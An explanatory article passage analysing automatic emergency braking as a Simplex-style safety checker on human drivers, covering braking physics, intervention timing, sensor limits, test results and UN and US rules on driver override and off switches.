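# Automatic emergency braking as a checker on the human driver

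## The checker idea and the car systems that fit it

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors and software indicate an imminent frontal crash. Otherwise, it leaves the driver in control. Nearly all new cars in the United States now have it, and most of them also have lane systems that warn a driver who drifts towards the lane line or steer the car back.

Control engineers call this division of labour the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller runs a machine, and a simpler, trusted system, the checker, overrides it before the machine reaches a state it cannot recover from. In a car with AEB, the unverified controller is the driver. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such designs, lists a human operator as one possible main controller and describes the approach as an attractive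 way to bound the behaviour of machine-learning systems. A learned driving policy, meaning a neural network trained to control a car, would be such a system. AEB has years of crash records and defect investigations, all involving a checker on human drivers, whom nobody can verify. Whether that record supports putting a similar checker on a learned policy depends first on how closely AEB matches the Simplex architecture.

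### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as an answer to a problem in factories. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described plants that put off improvements to their control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. In one of their anecdotes, a research department had raised yield and quality on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused the change because the last edit to the control code had brought the whole process down. The standard protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and take a majority vote, which didn't help because the copies all had the same bugs. Voting also made upgrades difficult, since a new version on a minority of the machines has no effect on the output, while a new version on the majority brings the system down if it contains an error.

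They solved this by no longer requiring the controllers to agree. Two controllers may issue quite different commands as long as both keep the plant (the system being controlled) within stated limits. The new controller can then run the plant while an old and well-understood one stands by. For a demonstration, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and let audience members rewrite the control software as it ran, with whatever bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but could not degrade it.

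The unverified component can be a person as well as software. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gave the example of a surgical patient who presses a button to receive morphine from an infusion pump. No one can verify the patient, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified routine checks that the result is in order. The routine also prevents the program from altering the items themselves. If the check fails or a timer runs out, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The output is correct however bad the fast program is, and would still be correct if a person replaced that program and sorted the list by hand. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation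 written under Sha, said that the combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other.

A program can check a sorted list before anyone uses it. With a physical machine such as a car, there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one, but engineers can often work out whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying it out. Sha's rule is therefore to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow every other command, even if it can't be shown to be the right one.

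Hobbs and colleagues divide a Simplex system into five parts. Besides the plant there is the primary controller, which does the normal driving or flying and issues a *desired* command. A backup controller continuously computes a safe command for the present state. A monitor compares the state of the plant with a safety boundary, and decision logic selects which of the two commands reaches the plant:

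- actual command = backup command, if the state has come to the edge of the safe set;
- actual command = desired command, everywhere else.

The safe set contains the states from which the backup action can still prevent the accident. When the system is well inside this set, the desired command passes through unaltered, and designers try to let it do so for as long as they can. For example, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, design the switching logic to maximise the time the advanced controller is active. The decision logic must also specify when to hand control back. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the state is safe again, while a latched design waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time passing or a person's approval.

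The safety argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, which makes the approach attractive when that controller is opaque. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the primary controller changes. They caution that the method should add to confidence in a system's safety and doesn't replace the need for some initial confidence in the primary controller.

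### A car approaching a wall

A system can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving straight at a wall. Their *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set, because no brakes could stop it in time.

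The boundary follows from school physics. Let *v* be the car's speed, *d* its distance from the wall and *a* the strongest deceleration its brakes can produce. Under full braking the car stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*). The state is safe if at least that much road remains:

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

Hobbs and colleagues get the same curve using the notation of control theory. They set the maximum deceleration to 1 and put the wall at position zero. The car's position is *x*₁, which is negative in front of the wall, and its speed is *x*₂. For a car moving towards the wall, they require −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² ≥ 0. Substituting −*d* for *x*₁ and *v* for *x*₂ gives *d* ≥ *v*²/2.

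A car braking hard on a dry road decelerates at about 8 metres per second squared. At that rate it needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second (36 km/h), 25 metres from 20 metres per second, and just over 56 metres from 30 metres per second. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The car travelling at 100 miles per hour would have needed about 125 metres to stop, but had only 0.6 metres.

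A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from the wall, is still intact, but it needs 25 metres to stop. If full braking begins at that instant, the car hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later, still moving at about 9 metres per second. Braking can no longer prevent the crash, even though it hasn't happened yet. A checker that waited for visible trouble would always act too late, so Simplex places its boundary at the last recoverable state.

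The switch has to come earlier in practice, because the monitor measures at intervals and brakes take a moment to build up force. If the car holds its speed for a delay of *t* seconds before full braking takes hold, the condition becomes *d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres to the 25-metre braking distance. If the driver is accelerating during the delay, the car needs more distance.

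Braking in a lost state is too late to prevent a crash but can still make it milder. The car in the example hits the wall at 9 metres per second instead of 20, with a fifth of the energy. Simplex theory doesn't capture this benefit, because it classes states only as recoverable or not, but it matters a good deal for road safety.

The safe set also depends on the backup action the designer chooses. Hobbs and colleagues stress that its existence, size and shape all depend on the controller. The formula above assumes braking in a straight line. A driver who plans to steer around an obstacle may be well outside the safe set for braking but in no danger, and a checker that can only brake cannot directly detect that plan.

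When the obstacle is another car instead of a wall, the designer has to make an assumption about what its driver will do. Suppose a car at 25 metres per second comes up behind one doing 15. If the car in front holds its speed, the car behind only has to slow by 10 metres per second, and a gap of 6.25 metres is enough. If the car in front may brake at any moment as hard as the car behind can, the gap has to be 25 metres, four times as much. Physics doesn't determine which assumption the designer should adopt.

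### What the driver-assistance systems do

Carmakers sell these systems under many brand names, but *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) gives a common set of definitions. The paper comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which pools vehicle data from carmakers with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

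*Forward collision warning* detects a potential collision with a vehicle ahead and alerts the driver, but does not brake. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) also warns the driver, then brakes automatically to help avoid the collision or make it less severe. *Pedestrian AEB* does the same for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside motor vehicles. *Lane departure warning* tracks the car's position in its lane and alerts the driver as the car approaches or crosses the markings. *Lane-keeping assistance* adds momentary steering to help keep the car in the lane.

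Lane-keeping assistance steers only momentarily, unlike the similar-sounding lane *centring* assistance, which steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of the lane. Adaptive cruise control also works continuously, managing speed and the gap to the car in front. A car that uses both systems at once, under a person's constant supervision, has partial automation. In Simplex terms, lane centring and adaptive cruise control take over part of the primary controller's job, but lane-keeping assistance does not. The industry's scale of driving automation makes the same distinction. It puts AEB and lane-keeping assistance at level 0, "no driving automation", because the driver is still doing all of the driving.

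Each system is meant to prevent a particular kind of crash. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) paired AEB with front-to-rear crashes, pedestrian AEB with single-vehicle frontal crashes involving people outside motor vehicles, and the lane systems with crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. The lane systems should also prevent some sideswipes, but PARTS left those out because crash reports did not show which vehicle had left its lane first.

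Every vehicle with AEB in the PARTS data also had forward collision warning. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), Congress passed a law calling for systems that alert the driver when a collision is imminent and apply the brakes "if the driver fails to do so".

### Automatic braking in Simplex terms

AEB matches the Simplex parts closely enough for the comparison to be useful. The plant is the car and the road and traffic in front of it. The primary controller is the driver, who gives the desired command through the pedals and steering wheel. When cruise control is on, the cruise controller supplies part of that command. The backup controller is very simple, since all it can do is brake hard. The monitor consists of forward-facing sensors, typically a camera, a radar or both, and software that uses their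 signals to estimate what lies ahead, how far away it is and how fast the gap is closing. The decision logic compares this estimate with a threshold, commands the brakes and later releases them.

Researchers in formal verification also treat automatic braking as a form of Simplex. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) wrote a general model of Simplex in a theorem prover at NASA's Langley Research Center. Any system that fits the model inherits its safety guarantee, even when the primary controller is a black box such as a neural network. They used an automatic vehicle braking system as their proof of concept.

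Lane-keeping assistance fits the Simplex design a little less well. Simplex switches from one command to another, whereas lane-keeping assistance usually adds a small correction while the driver keeps steering. This is closer to a related design that Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, in which the checker makes the smallest change to the desired command that keeps the system safe. They list published lane-keeping controllers under both designs.

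A production car departs from the textbook in several ways, and the most important is that its monitor has to estimate the state. Sha and colleagues assumed that the states of the plant are observable, which is reasonable for an inverted pendulum because a sensor on the pivot reads the angle. No sensor on a car directly measures the distance to the nearest thing the car must not hit. The monitor has to infer from images and radar echoes that an object exists, that it is solid and that it lies in the car's path, and any of these inferences can be wrong. The formula *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) is exact, but the *d* and *v* that go into it are estimates. Hobbs and colleagues describe the two errors that can result. In a missed detection, the monitor fails to detect an imminent violation, and in a false alarm, it triggers the backup when no violation was near. In AEB, a false alarm is false braking.

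The Simplex argument requires proof about the simple, "trusted" parts instead of the complicated controller. Sha asks for formal verification that faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt those parts, that they run on time, and that they work correctly under every fault the designer has allowed for. An engineer can hope to prove such things about AEB's command to brake, which is simple. Its perception is much more complicated, and nobody has a comparable proof that a camera system will recognise a pedestrian at night.

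Textbook Simplex also keeps the primary controller inside the safe set. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated main flight software is supposed to stay within the conditions that a second set of control laws, originally developed for the older 747, can handle. Drivers are under no similar restriction, and production AEB brakes later than the safe-set rule requires, so a driver can leave the safe set before the brakes come on. The decision logic also doesn't always have final control in a car, since the driver can often cancel the braking with the accelerator or the steering wheel. The leading example used by Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system, likewise lets the pilot interrupt it.

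Forward collision warning has no counterpart among the five Simplex parts. It is useful only because the primary controller is a person, who may have looked away and can correct the mistake when warned. Some of the benefit of a car with AEB may therefore come from the warning rather than the braking, and it is not clear that a learned policy would respond to a warning in the same way.

### How common the systems are

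Automatic braking spread through the US market mainly by voluntary agreement. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, and NHTSA brokered a commitment by 20 carmakers to put AEB on at least 95% of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for a heavier group, rated at up to 10,000 pounds, that includes large pickups and vans. On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that the carmakers had met the second target. Stellantis was the last to do so, with AEB on all the vehicles in the heavier group that it built in the year to August 2026.

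The commitment's performance requirement was low. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass even if it hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. IIHS says many current systems do far better. Since 2024, it has tested them at higher speeds and with motorcycle and semitrailer targets.

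A federal standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 is much stricter. It requires systems to be able to prevent collisions with other vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Carmakers were to comply by September 2029, but NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 in a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In it, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says AEB is standard on almost all light-duty vehicles but concedes that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

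The PARTS data cover about 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, and roughly 47 million of them have AEB.

| System | Model year 2015 | Model year 2019 | Model year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | 12.8% | 57.8% | 94.0% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 4.0% | 56.3% | 94.0% |
| Pedestrian AEB | 1.4% | 48.8% | 91.9% |
| Lane departure warning | 12.6% | 62.1% | 92.5% |
| Lane-keeping assistance | 1.4% | 49.6% | 86.3% |

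The PARTS carmakers account for about 80% of the US market, and the 2023 column covers only vehicles built by the end of July that year. The carmakers themselves reported which vehicles met each definition, and PARTS did not test the systems' performance, so weak and strong systems count the same.

New cars are a small part of the traffic, though. A new safety feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road, according to *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS. In an earlier edition, HLDI estimated that 23% of registered US vehicles had AEB in 2022 and that 47% would have it by 2027. If that is about right, more than half of the vehicles on American roads at the end of 2026 still have no automatic braking.

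## When automatic emergency braking decides to brake

Under the Simplex rule, AEB would brake at the edge of the safe set, the last moment when full braking can still stop the car in time. Many production systems have waited longer, because the driver might still steer around the obstacle. The delay makes almost no difference at city speeds, but on a motorway it means that braking can only make a crash less severe when it could have prevented it.

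The running example is a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary car in its lane while the driver looks at a phone.

### Finding an obstacle in the car's path

The most common sensor set is a long-range radar with a single camera. It was on 69% of US passenger-car models in 2023, according to AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a track-test report from the American motoring club. In the system described in Volvo Cars' *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake* (2008), a radar in the grille detects objects and measures their distance, and a camera behind the rear-view mirror determines what they are.

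The software then has to identify objects from separate measurements and track how they move. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes how an experimental vehicle with a laser scanner does this. The program discards every laser return from outside the strip of road that the car is about to cover. It groups neighbouring returns into objects, matches each object with its counterpart in the previous scan, and estimates the object's motion from the change. An object's position is available at once, but a reliable speed takes several scans. The program therefore brakes immediately for something that is already close and blocking the way, and otherwise waits for several scans in a row to agree, so that one noisy measurement doesn't stop the car. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres during each tenth of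 a second of waiting.

An object matters to AEB only if the car is going to hit it. The vehicle in that experiment receives a planned path from its self-driving computer, but a human driver supplies none, so AEB has to predict the path. The module described in Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, part of an open-source driving system, can do this by assuming that the car's current speed and rate of turn stay constant, which gives a circular path. If it ignored the turn on a bend with a radius of 200 metres, its prediction for 40 metres ahead would be 4 metres to one side of the road's actual course, which is more than the width of a lane.

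Pan and colleagues simulated a stationary obstacle at the outer edge of a bend and compared three ways of drawing the monitored strip. When the strip followed the whole area swept by the car's body, the program detected the obstacle in every trial and the car stopped in time. With a parallelogram, the program detected the obstacle too late, and with a simple strip drawn from two points, it often missed the obstacle. Widening the strip doesn't solve this, because kerbs and parked cars then look like obstacles.

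The system also has to predict where a pedestrian will be when the car arrives. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 2.8 metres in two seconds. If the car is two seconds away, someone 3 metres to the side and walking towards its path will be in front of it when it arrives, while someone already crossing the middle of the lane will have walked clear. The pedestrian may also stop before reaching the car's path. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues assumed that a walking person needs about a metre to stop, and let their simulated system intervene only when the pedestrian was closer to the car's path than that.

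### Time to collision and required deceleration

Once the software has an obstacle in the path, it can calculate how urgent the situation is. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and *v* the closing speed. Two quantities do most of the work:

- time to collision = *d*/*v*
- required deceleration = *v*²/(2*d*)

The second is the safe-set formula rearranged to give the braking needed instead of the distance. At 40 metres, the car in the example is 2.9 seconds from impact and could stop with gentle braking of 2.4 m/s². At 20 metres, it has 1.4 seconds and needs 4.8 m/s². At 10.7 metres, it has 0.77 seconds and needs 9 m/s², close to the limit of a car's tyres on a dry road.

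At the same time to collision, a faster car has to brake harder to stop in time. With 1.5 seconds left, a car doing 50 km/h needs to brake at 4.6 m/s², which is well below the limit. A car doing 100 km/h needs 9.3 m/s², which is above it. A threshold set only in seconds will therefore trigger braking either early in town or late on the motorway.

Time to collision also fails in the common case where the car in front starts to brake while it is still the faster of the two, because the gap is still growing and no time to collision exists yet. *Emergency Brake Assistant for Automatically Decelerating a Vehicle to Prevent a Collision* (Reinisch, 2012), a BMW patent application, therefore adds a minimum following distance, which the software can check whichever car is faster.

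### Warning, partial braking and full braking

Production systems usually brake harder as impact gets closer. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz PRE-SAFE® Brake* (2010), from the European crash-testing programme, describes an early system that warns the driver about 2.5 seconds before impact. If the driver then brakes, however lightly, the car adds whatever force it needs to stop. If the driver does nothing, partial braking starts about 1.5 seconds before impact and the seat belts tighten. The car brakes fully only when the system determines that the crash is unavoidable. FenderBender's *Mercedes Autonomous Braking Can Reduce Crash Severity*, a trade-press article, puts the partial braking at up to 0.4 g, about 40% of the car's maximum braking.

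Bosch's *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions* describes almost the same sequence. Its system also readies the brakes before warning the driver, and follows the warning with a short jerk of the brakes. Bosch says the partial braking gives the driver "valuable time to react". In both designs, the early stages are meant to get the driver to act, and the system brakes with full force only after they fail to do so.

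A warning has to come early enough to be useful but not so early that it interrupts ordinary driving. In *Developing an inverse time-to-collision crash alert timing approach*, Kiefer and colleagues studied where ordinary driving ends by having drivers approach a dummy car on a test track and brake or steer at the last second. They fitted a model of warning times to 3,536 of the braking trials.

The warning doesn't always come before the braking. Mercedes-Benz's owner's manual page *Distance warning function* says that in especially critical situations the car may warn and brake at the same moment. AAA found that the gap between warning and braking varied widely among cars driven at 35 mph (56 km/h) towards a stationary target. A 2024 Subaru Outback warned its driver about 3.2 seconds before impact and braked about 1.2 seconds after that. A 2024 Nissan Rogue did both at practically the same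 time, which left the driver no chance to respond to the warning.

The effect of a partial braking stage depends on how hard it brakes. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) quotes a published scheme with three steps: 3 m/s² from 2 seconds before impact, 6 m/s² from 1.6 seconds and 10 m/s² from 0.7 seconds. If the brakes reach each level instantly and hold it until the next, a car doing 50 km/h stops about 7 metres short of a stationary obstacle without reaching the third step, while a car doing 100 km/h goes through all three and still hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h.

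### Why many systems wait

Reinisch calls the problem behind the late full braking an "intervention dilemma". The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, but the distance it needs to swerve grows only in proportion to speed. At high speed, steering can therefore still prevent a crash for a time after braking no longer can. A driver who plans to overtake closely may enter that period on purpose, and would experience automatic braking as a fault. According to Reinisch, carmakers also had to consider product liability, and the systems then on sale did not brake until the driver could no longer avoid the crash by braking or steering.

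The last moments to brake and to swerve are easy to calculate if the brakes and steering respond without delay. A car with closing speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* has to start braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before impact. For the swerve, let *y* be the sideways distance the car has to move and *b* its sideways acceleration. Starting from zero sideways speed, it moves *bt*²/2 in *t* seconds, so it has to start steering at least √(2*y*/*b*) seconds before impact, whatever the closing speed.

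With 9 m/s² of braking, the last moment to brake is 0.77 seconds before impact at 50 km/h and 1.54 seconds before impact at 100 km/h. Swerving 2 metres at 7 m/s² takes 0.76 seconds at either speed, so the last moment to swerve is 0.76 seconds before impact. The last column below gives the speed at which the car hits a stationary obstacle if full braking starts only when both moments have arrived.

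| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.76 s | no impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.76 s | 7 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 1.08 s | 0.76 s | 38 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.76 s | 71 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 2.01 s | 0.76 s | 103 km/h |

The two moments coincide at 49 km/h. Below that speed, the system can wait for the driver and still stop in time, because braking is the later option. At 50 km/h the car nearly stops in time, hitting the obstacle at 7 km/h. At 100 km/h the system begins to brake 21 metres from the obstacle but needs 43 metres to stop. It can't prevent the collision, but it still removes about half of the car's energy, which may well determine whether the people inside survive.

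A driver can avoid a collision by braking or steering, but the checker can only brake. If it waits until the driver can no longer avoid the collision either way, then at 100 km/h it intervenes almost 0.8 seconds after the last moment when braking could have prevented it. In Simplex terms, the checker takes over outside the safe set, where its backup can reduce the harm but can't guarantee safety. This results from the choice of when to intervene, and would be true even with perfect sensors.

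A Volvo system from the same period performed similarly. Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson (2010) reported in *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection* that it could avoid crashes at up to 35 km/h and, at higher speeds, reduce the impact speed by 35 km/h.

The crossover speed depends on the obstacle and on how well the driver can swerve. Esquer and colleagues at the Spanish test company Applus IDIADA simulated a full lane change that a skilled driver could manage, and allowed for the time the brakes take to build up force. With a stationary car directly ahead, the driver could steer later than brake from about 60 km/h, where the last moment to brake was 1.09 seconds before impact and the last moment to steer was 1.01 seconds. If the obstacle blocked only half of the car's width, the crossover fell to about 50 km/h. On a road with half the grip, a car needs twice as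 long to brake but only 1.4 times as long to swerve, so a system that waits until the driver can no longer swerve prevents less of the impact. In the simple model, a car that waits this long at 50 km/h hits at about 28 km/h, even if the system knows the road is slippery.

With a cyclist or pedestrian, the designer also has to decide whether the system should consider that person's ability to avoid the crash or only the car's. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) modelled several prototype algorithms that all began with light braking of 4 m/s² and could increase it to 9 m/s². One delayed the hard braking until neither the car nor the cyclist could avoid the crash by swerving. Another considered only what the car could do. The first can brake later because it allows for the possibility that the cyclist will swerve out of the way.

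### The delay that the example leaves out

Real systems need time to recognise a hazard and build up brake force. Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, measured this time in ten cars built between 2019 and 2022. A pedestrian dummy moved out from behind a fence as each car approached at 20 or 30 mph, and Taylor timed how long the car took to reach its full braking rate after half of the dummy became visible. In the 195 runs where the brakes came on, the median was 1.17 seconds and the range was 0.76 to 1.97 seconds. The cars had typically slowed by less than 2 mph by then.

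At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car covers almost 16 metres during the median delay of 1.17 seconds. Full braking at 9 m/s² needs to begin about 0.75 seconds before impact at that speed, so the pedestrian needs to be visible roughly 1.9 seconds before impact. Taylor's dummy appeared 1.4 to 1.8 seconds before impact, and some of the cars hit it. In this case, a car can leave the safe set without any deliberate wait, because the hazard appears too late. Taylor cautions against applying the figures to hazards that develop slowly, where a system may delay braking on purpose and the delay would mean something else.

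### What NASA's braking proof guarantees

Slagel and colleagues used automatic braking as the example in their NASA model of Simplex. The car starts from rest and drives straight towards a fixed wall. An unverified controller may accelerate in any way up to a limit *A*, and the backup brakes at the same rate *A*. The researchers proved that if the checker acts in time, the car never comes closer to the wall than a distance chosen in advance.

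Acceleration and braking have the same limit, *A*. Let *L* be the length of road from the start to the closest permitted point. A car that accelerates from rest at the limit for the first half of *L* reaches a speed of √(*AL*). Braking at *A* from that speed takes a distance of *AL*/(2*A*), or *L*/2, which is the half that remains. With 100 metres of road and a limit of 8 m/s², the car could reach 102 km/h at the halfway mark and still stop in the last 50 metres. The backup is therefore certain to succeed if it takes over in the first half, whatever the other controller has been doing.

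The monitor checks the car only at intervals, and the car might cross the halfway mark just after a check. Slagel and colleagues therefore place the switching point earlier and set a maximum time between checks. They found that limit while trying to complete the proof, which is a good argument for doing such proofs.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor knows the car's position and speed exactly, the wall is where the model places it, and the brakes reach full strength at once. It also relies on the car starting from rest, which puts it inside the safe set with the wall already in view. But a driver doing 100 km/h can come round a bend and find a stopped lorry 30 metres ahead, and no checker that can only brake will prevent that crash.

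Production AEB doesn't meet most of these assumptions, and the systems Reinisch describes also don't follow the switching rule. At 100 km/h, with the braking figures from the worked example, a checker that followed the proof would brake with at least 43 metres left, while the waiting system brakes with 21 metres left. The model doesn't include a driver who might steer around the wall, so waiting has no benefit in it.

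### How newer systems brake earlier

A system can brake earlier without surprising many drivers if it first works out whether a swerve is realistic. The system in Reinisch's patent application estimates how long the driver needs to react, allowing about 0.2 seconds to perceive the situation, a variable time to decide and 0.3 seconds to move a foot to the pedal. It also rates the chance of a lane change from 0 to 1 by checking for space beside, ahead of and behind the car. If the next lane is full, or the driver could not react before it is too late to steer clear, the system brakes at the last moment when braking can still avoid the crash. If the lane is free and the driver still has time to use it, the system waits until the estimated reaction time has passed. If the driver is already braking or steering adequately, it waits until the last moment when steering can still avoid the crash.

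Coelingh and colleagues noted in 2010 that carmakers were already making AEB brake "earlier and stronger". AAA's tests distinguish the two changes. The club drove older and newer versions of three models at a stationary dummy car. At 35 mph, the 2018 Nissan Rogue started braking about 1.1 seconds before impact and hit the target in all five runs, at an average of 25 mph. The 2024 Rogue started at about 1.8 seconds and stopped every time. The 2024 Jeep Grand Cherokee also stopped every time, but because it braked harder. It started braking at about 1.15 seconds, hardly earlier than the 2017 model, which hit the target at an average of 24 mph. Based on AAA's measurements, the 2017 Jeep's deceleration averaged about 3.5 m/s² between the start of braking and the impact, while the 2024 Jeep's averaged about 7.8 m/s² until it stopped.

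At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² has to start at least 0.87 seconds before impact to stop in time. All of these cars started earlier than that, so even the older ones could still have prevented the crash with full braking, but they didn't brake hard enough. The 2024 models also started in time at 45 mph, where the minimum is 1.12 seconds. The Outback and the Rogue stopped in every run, though the Rogue twice had only about two inches to spare, and the Jeep touched the target at 5 mph or less. Reinisch's 2012 description of late intervention therefore doesn't fit these newer cars well at moderate speeds.

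Performance was much worse at 55 mph (89 km/h). The 2024 Rogue neither warned nor braked in two attempts, and the test driver had to swerve. The 2024 Outback braked in all five runs, but it started between 2.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact and hit the target at 8 to 29 mph. That much variation is more likely to come from unreliable detection at long range than from a deliberate wait until the last moment when the driver could steer away.

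Test programmes now push carmakers to make AEB brake earlier. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* describes trials at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. In the worked example, a system that waits until the driver can no longer steer clear hits the target at 38 km/h from a starting speed of 70 km/h. NHTSA's federal standard goes further, requiring AEB to work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians, though its no-contact tests end at 100 km/h. AAA points out that the fully automatic tests stop at 50 mph (80 km/h), and that above this the standard relies on the driver braking too, with the system adding force. Even from 80 km/h, a system that waited that long would hit the target at about 50 km/h. To pass, a system has to brake while the driver could still steer clear, which means more braking that some drivers will consider unnecessary. The standard also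 includes two tests for false activation.

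## Whether the driver or the checker has the final say

A driver who considers automatic braking unnecessary can usually cancel it by pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel. In the textbook Simplex architecture, the primary controller cannot override the backup, so the safety argument holds however bad that controller is. The same argument does not hold for automatic braking that the driver can override, because the driver can also cancel it when it is needed.

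Letting the driver override the checker gives up some protection, but there are good reasons to allow it. The checker may be braking for something harmless, or the driver may have a plan that the checker can't detect, such as steering around the obstacle. An override helps when the driver knows more than the checker, but it does harm when the driver is confused, half asleep or pressing the wrong pedal.

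### Override, off switches and release

An override cancels one intervention and leaves the system on for the next. Tesla drivers, for example, have pressed the accelerator to override unexpected slowing. An off switch cancels every intervention in advance, including those the driver would have needed, and a driver who turned the system off last week may have forgotten about it. Overriding also requires the driver to be alert during the emergency, while anyone can press a switch beforehand.

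The designer must also decide when the checker gives control back. Suppose the AEB in the running example is unlatched and brakes at 9 m/s² whenever the required deceleration reaches 4.8 m/s². At 50 km/h, this happens 20 metres from the stationary car. After 0.2 seconds of braking, the required deceleration has fallen to 4.2 m/s², so the system releases the brakes. Less than 0.2 seconds later, it is back to 4.8 m/s² and the system brakes again. The brakes would pulse all the way to the stationary car. Hobbs and colleagues call this effect chatter and warn that it can wear out the machinery and feel abrupt to passengers.

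A latched system avoids chatter by braking until, for example, the car has stopped, but this also makes its mistakes last longer. If it brakes fully for a shadow at 100 km/h and releases only at a standstill, the car will be stationary in a motorway lane about three seconds later. The longer a checker keeps braking, the more the driver needs a way to override it.

### What the UN and US rules allow

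UN Regulation No. 152, which covers AEB in cars and vans, gives the driver the final say. The driver can take control at any point during an intervention through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. The equivalent regulation for lorries and buses, No. 131, has the same provision in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Under that version, false warnings and false braking should also not be so frequent that they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

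Regulation 152 also permits an off switch for AEB, provided that drivers can't easily operate it by accident. In some cars, switching off stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, also switches off AEB. A proposed amendment would require at least two deliberate actions in that case, according to *UN R152* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

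The US standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter about off switches. Once it takes effect, carmakers may not install a control whose sole purpose is to turn AEB off, except in certain cases related to law enforcement. AEB may still turn off as a side effect when the driver selects another function, such as a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive. The system may also shut down when it detects a malfunction, as long as it alerts the driver.

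Volkswagen and the main US carmakers' association petitioned for a manual switch to turn automatic braking off, and NHTSA (2024) refused. The petitioners said automatic braking might be unwelcome or dangerous in situations such as racetracks, off-road driving, parades and support cars in cycling races. They also mentioned a roof-mounted kayak that overhangs the windscreen and triggers the sensors. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and deactivate itself. Under this approach, the checker's own software mostly determines when the checker is turned off.

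Volkswagen also submitted data on how European drivers use the switch. In a fleet of over 30,000 cars that made more than 12 million trips, only 0.2% of the cars had their AEB switched off more than ten times. The petitioners concluded that drivers had deactivated AEB on fewer than 0.005% of trips, but that doesn't seem to follow. Those 0.2%, about 60 cars, account for over 600 deactivations, which is already about 0.005% of 12 million. This count leaves out every driver who used the switch ten times or fewer. The true share may still be tiny, but the published figures don't establish an upper limit. NHTSA rejected the data for a different reason, that American roads and driving habits differ from European ones.

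NHTSA says that the standard for AEB performance requires only that the car not touch the target in the tests, and doesn't dictate when or how hard it brakes. That seems to leave carmakers to decide how firmly a driver has to press a pedal or steer to cancel the braking. An American driver would then be unable to turn AEB off in advance but could still override it while the car is braking.

### Two workable plans that fail together

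A driver who can always override the checker is protected from its mistakes but not from their own, and the reverse is true if the checker can always override the driver. In 2013 the Austrian computer scientist Hermann Kopetz and his colleague Stefan Poledna proposed allocating control according to how attentive the driver is and how critical the situation is.

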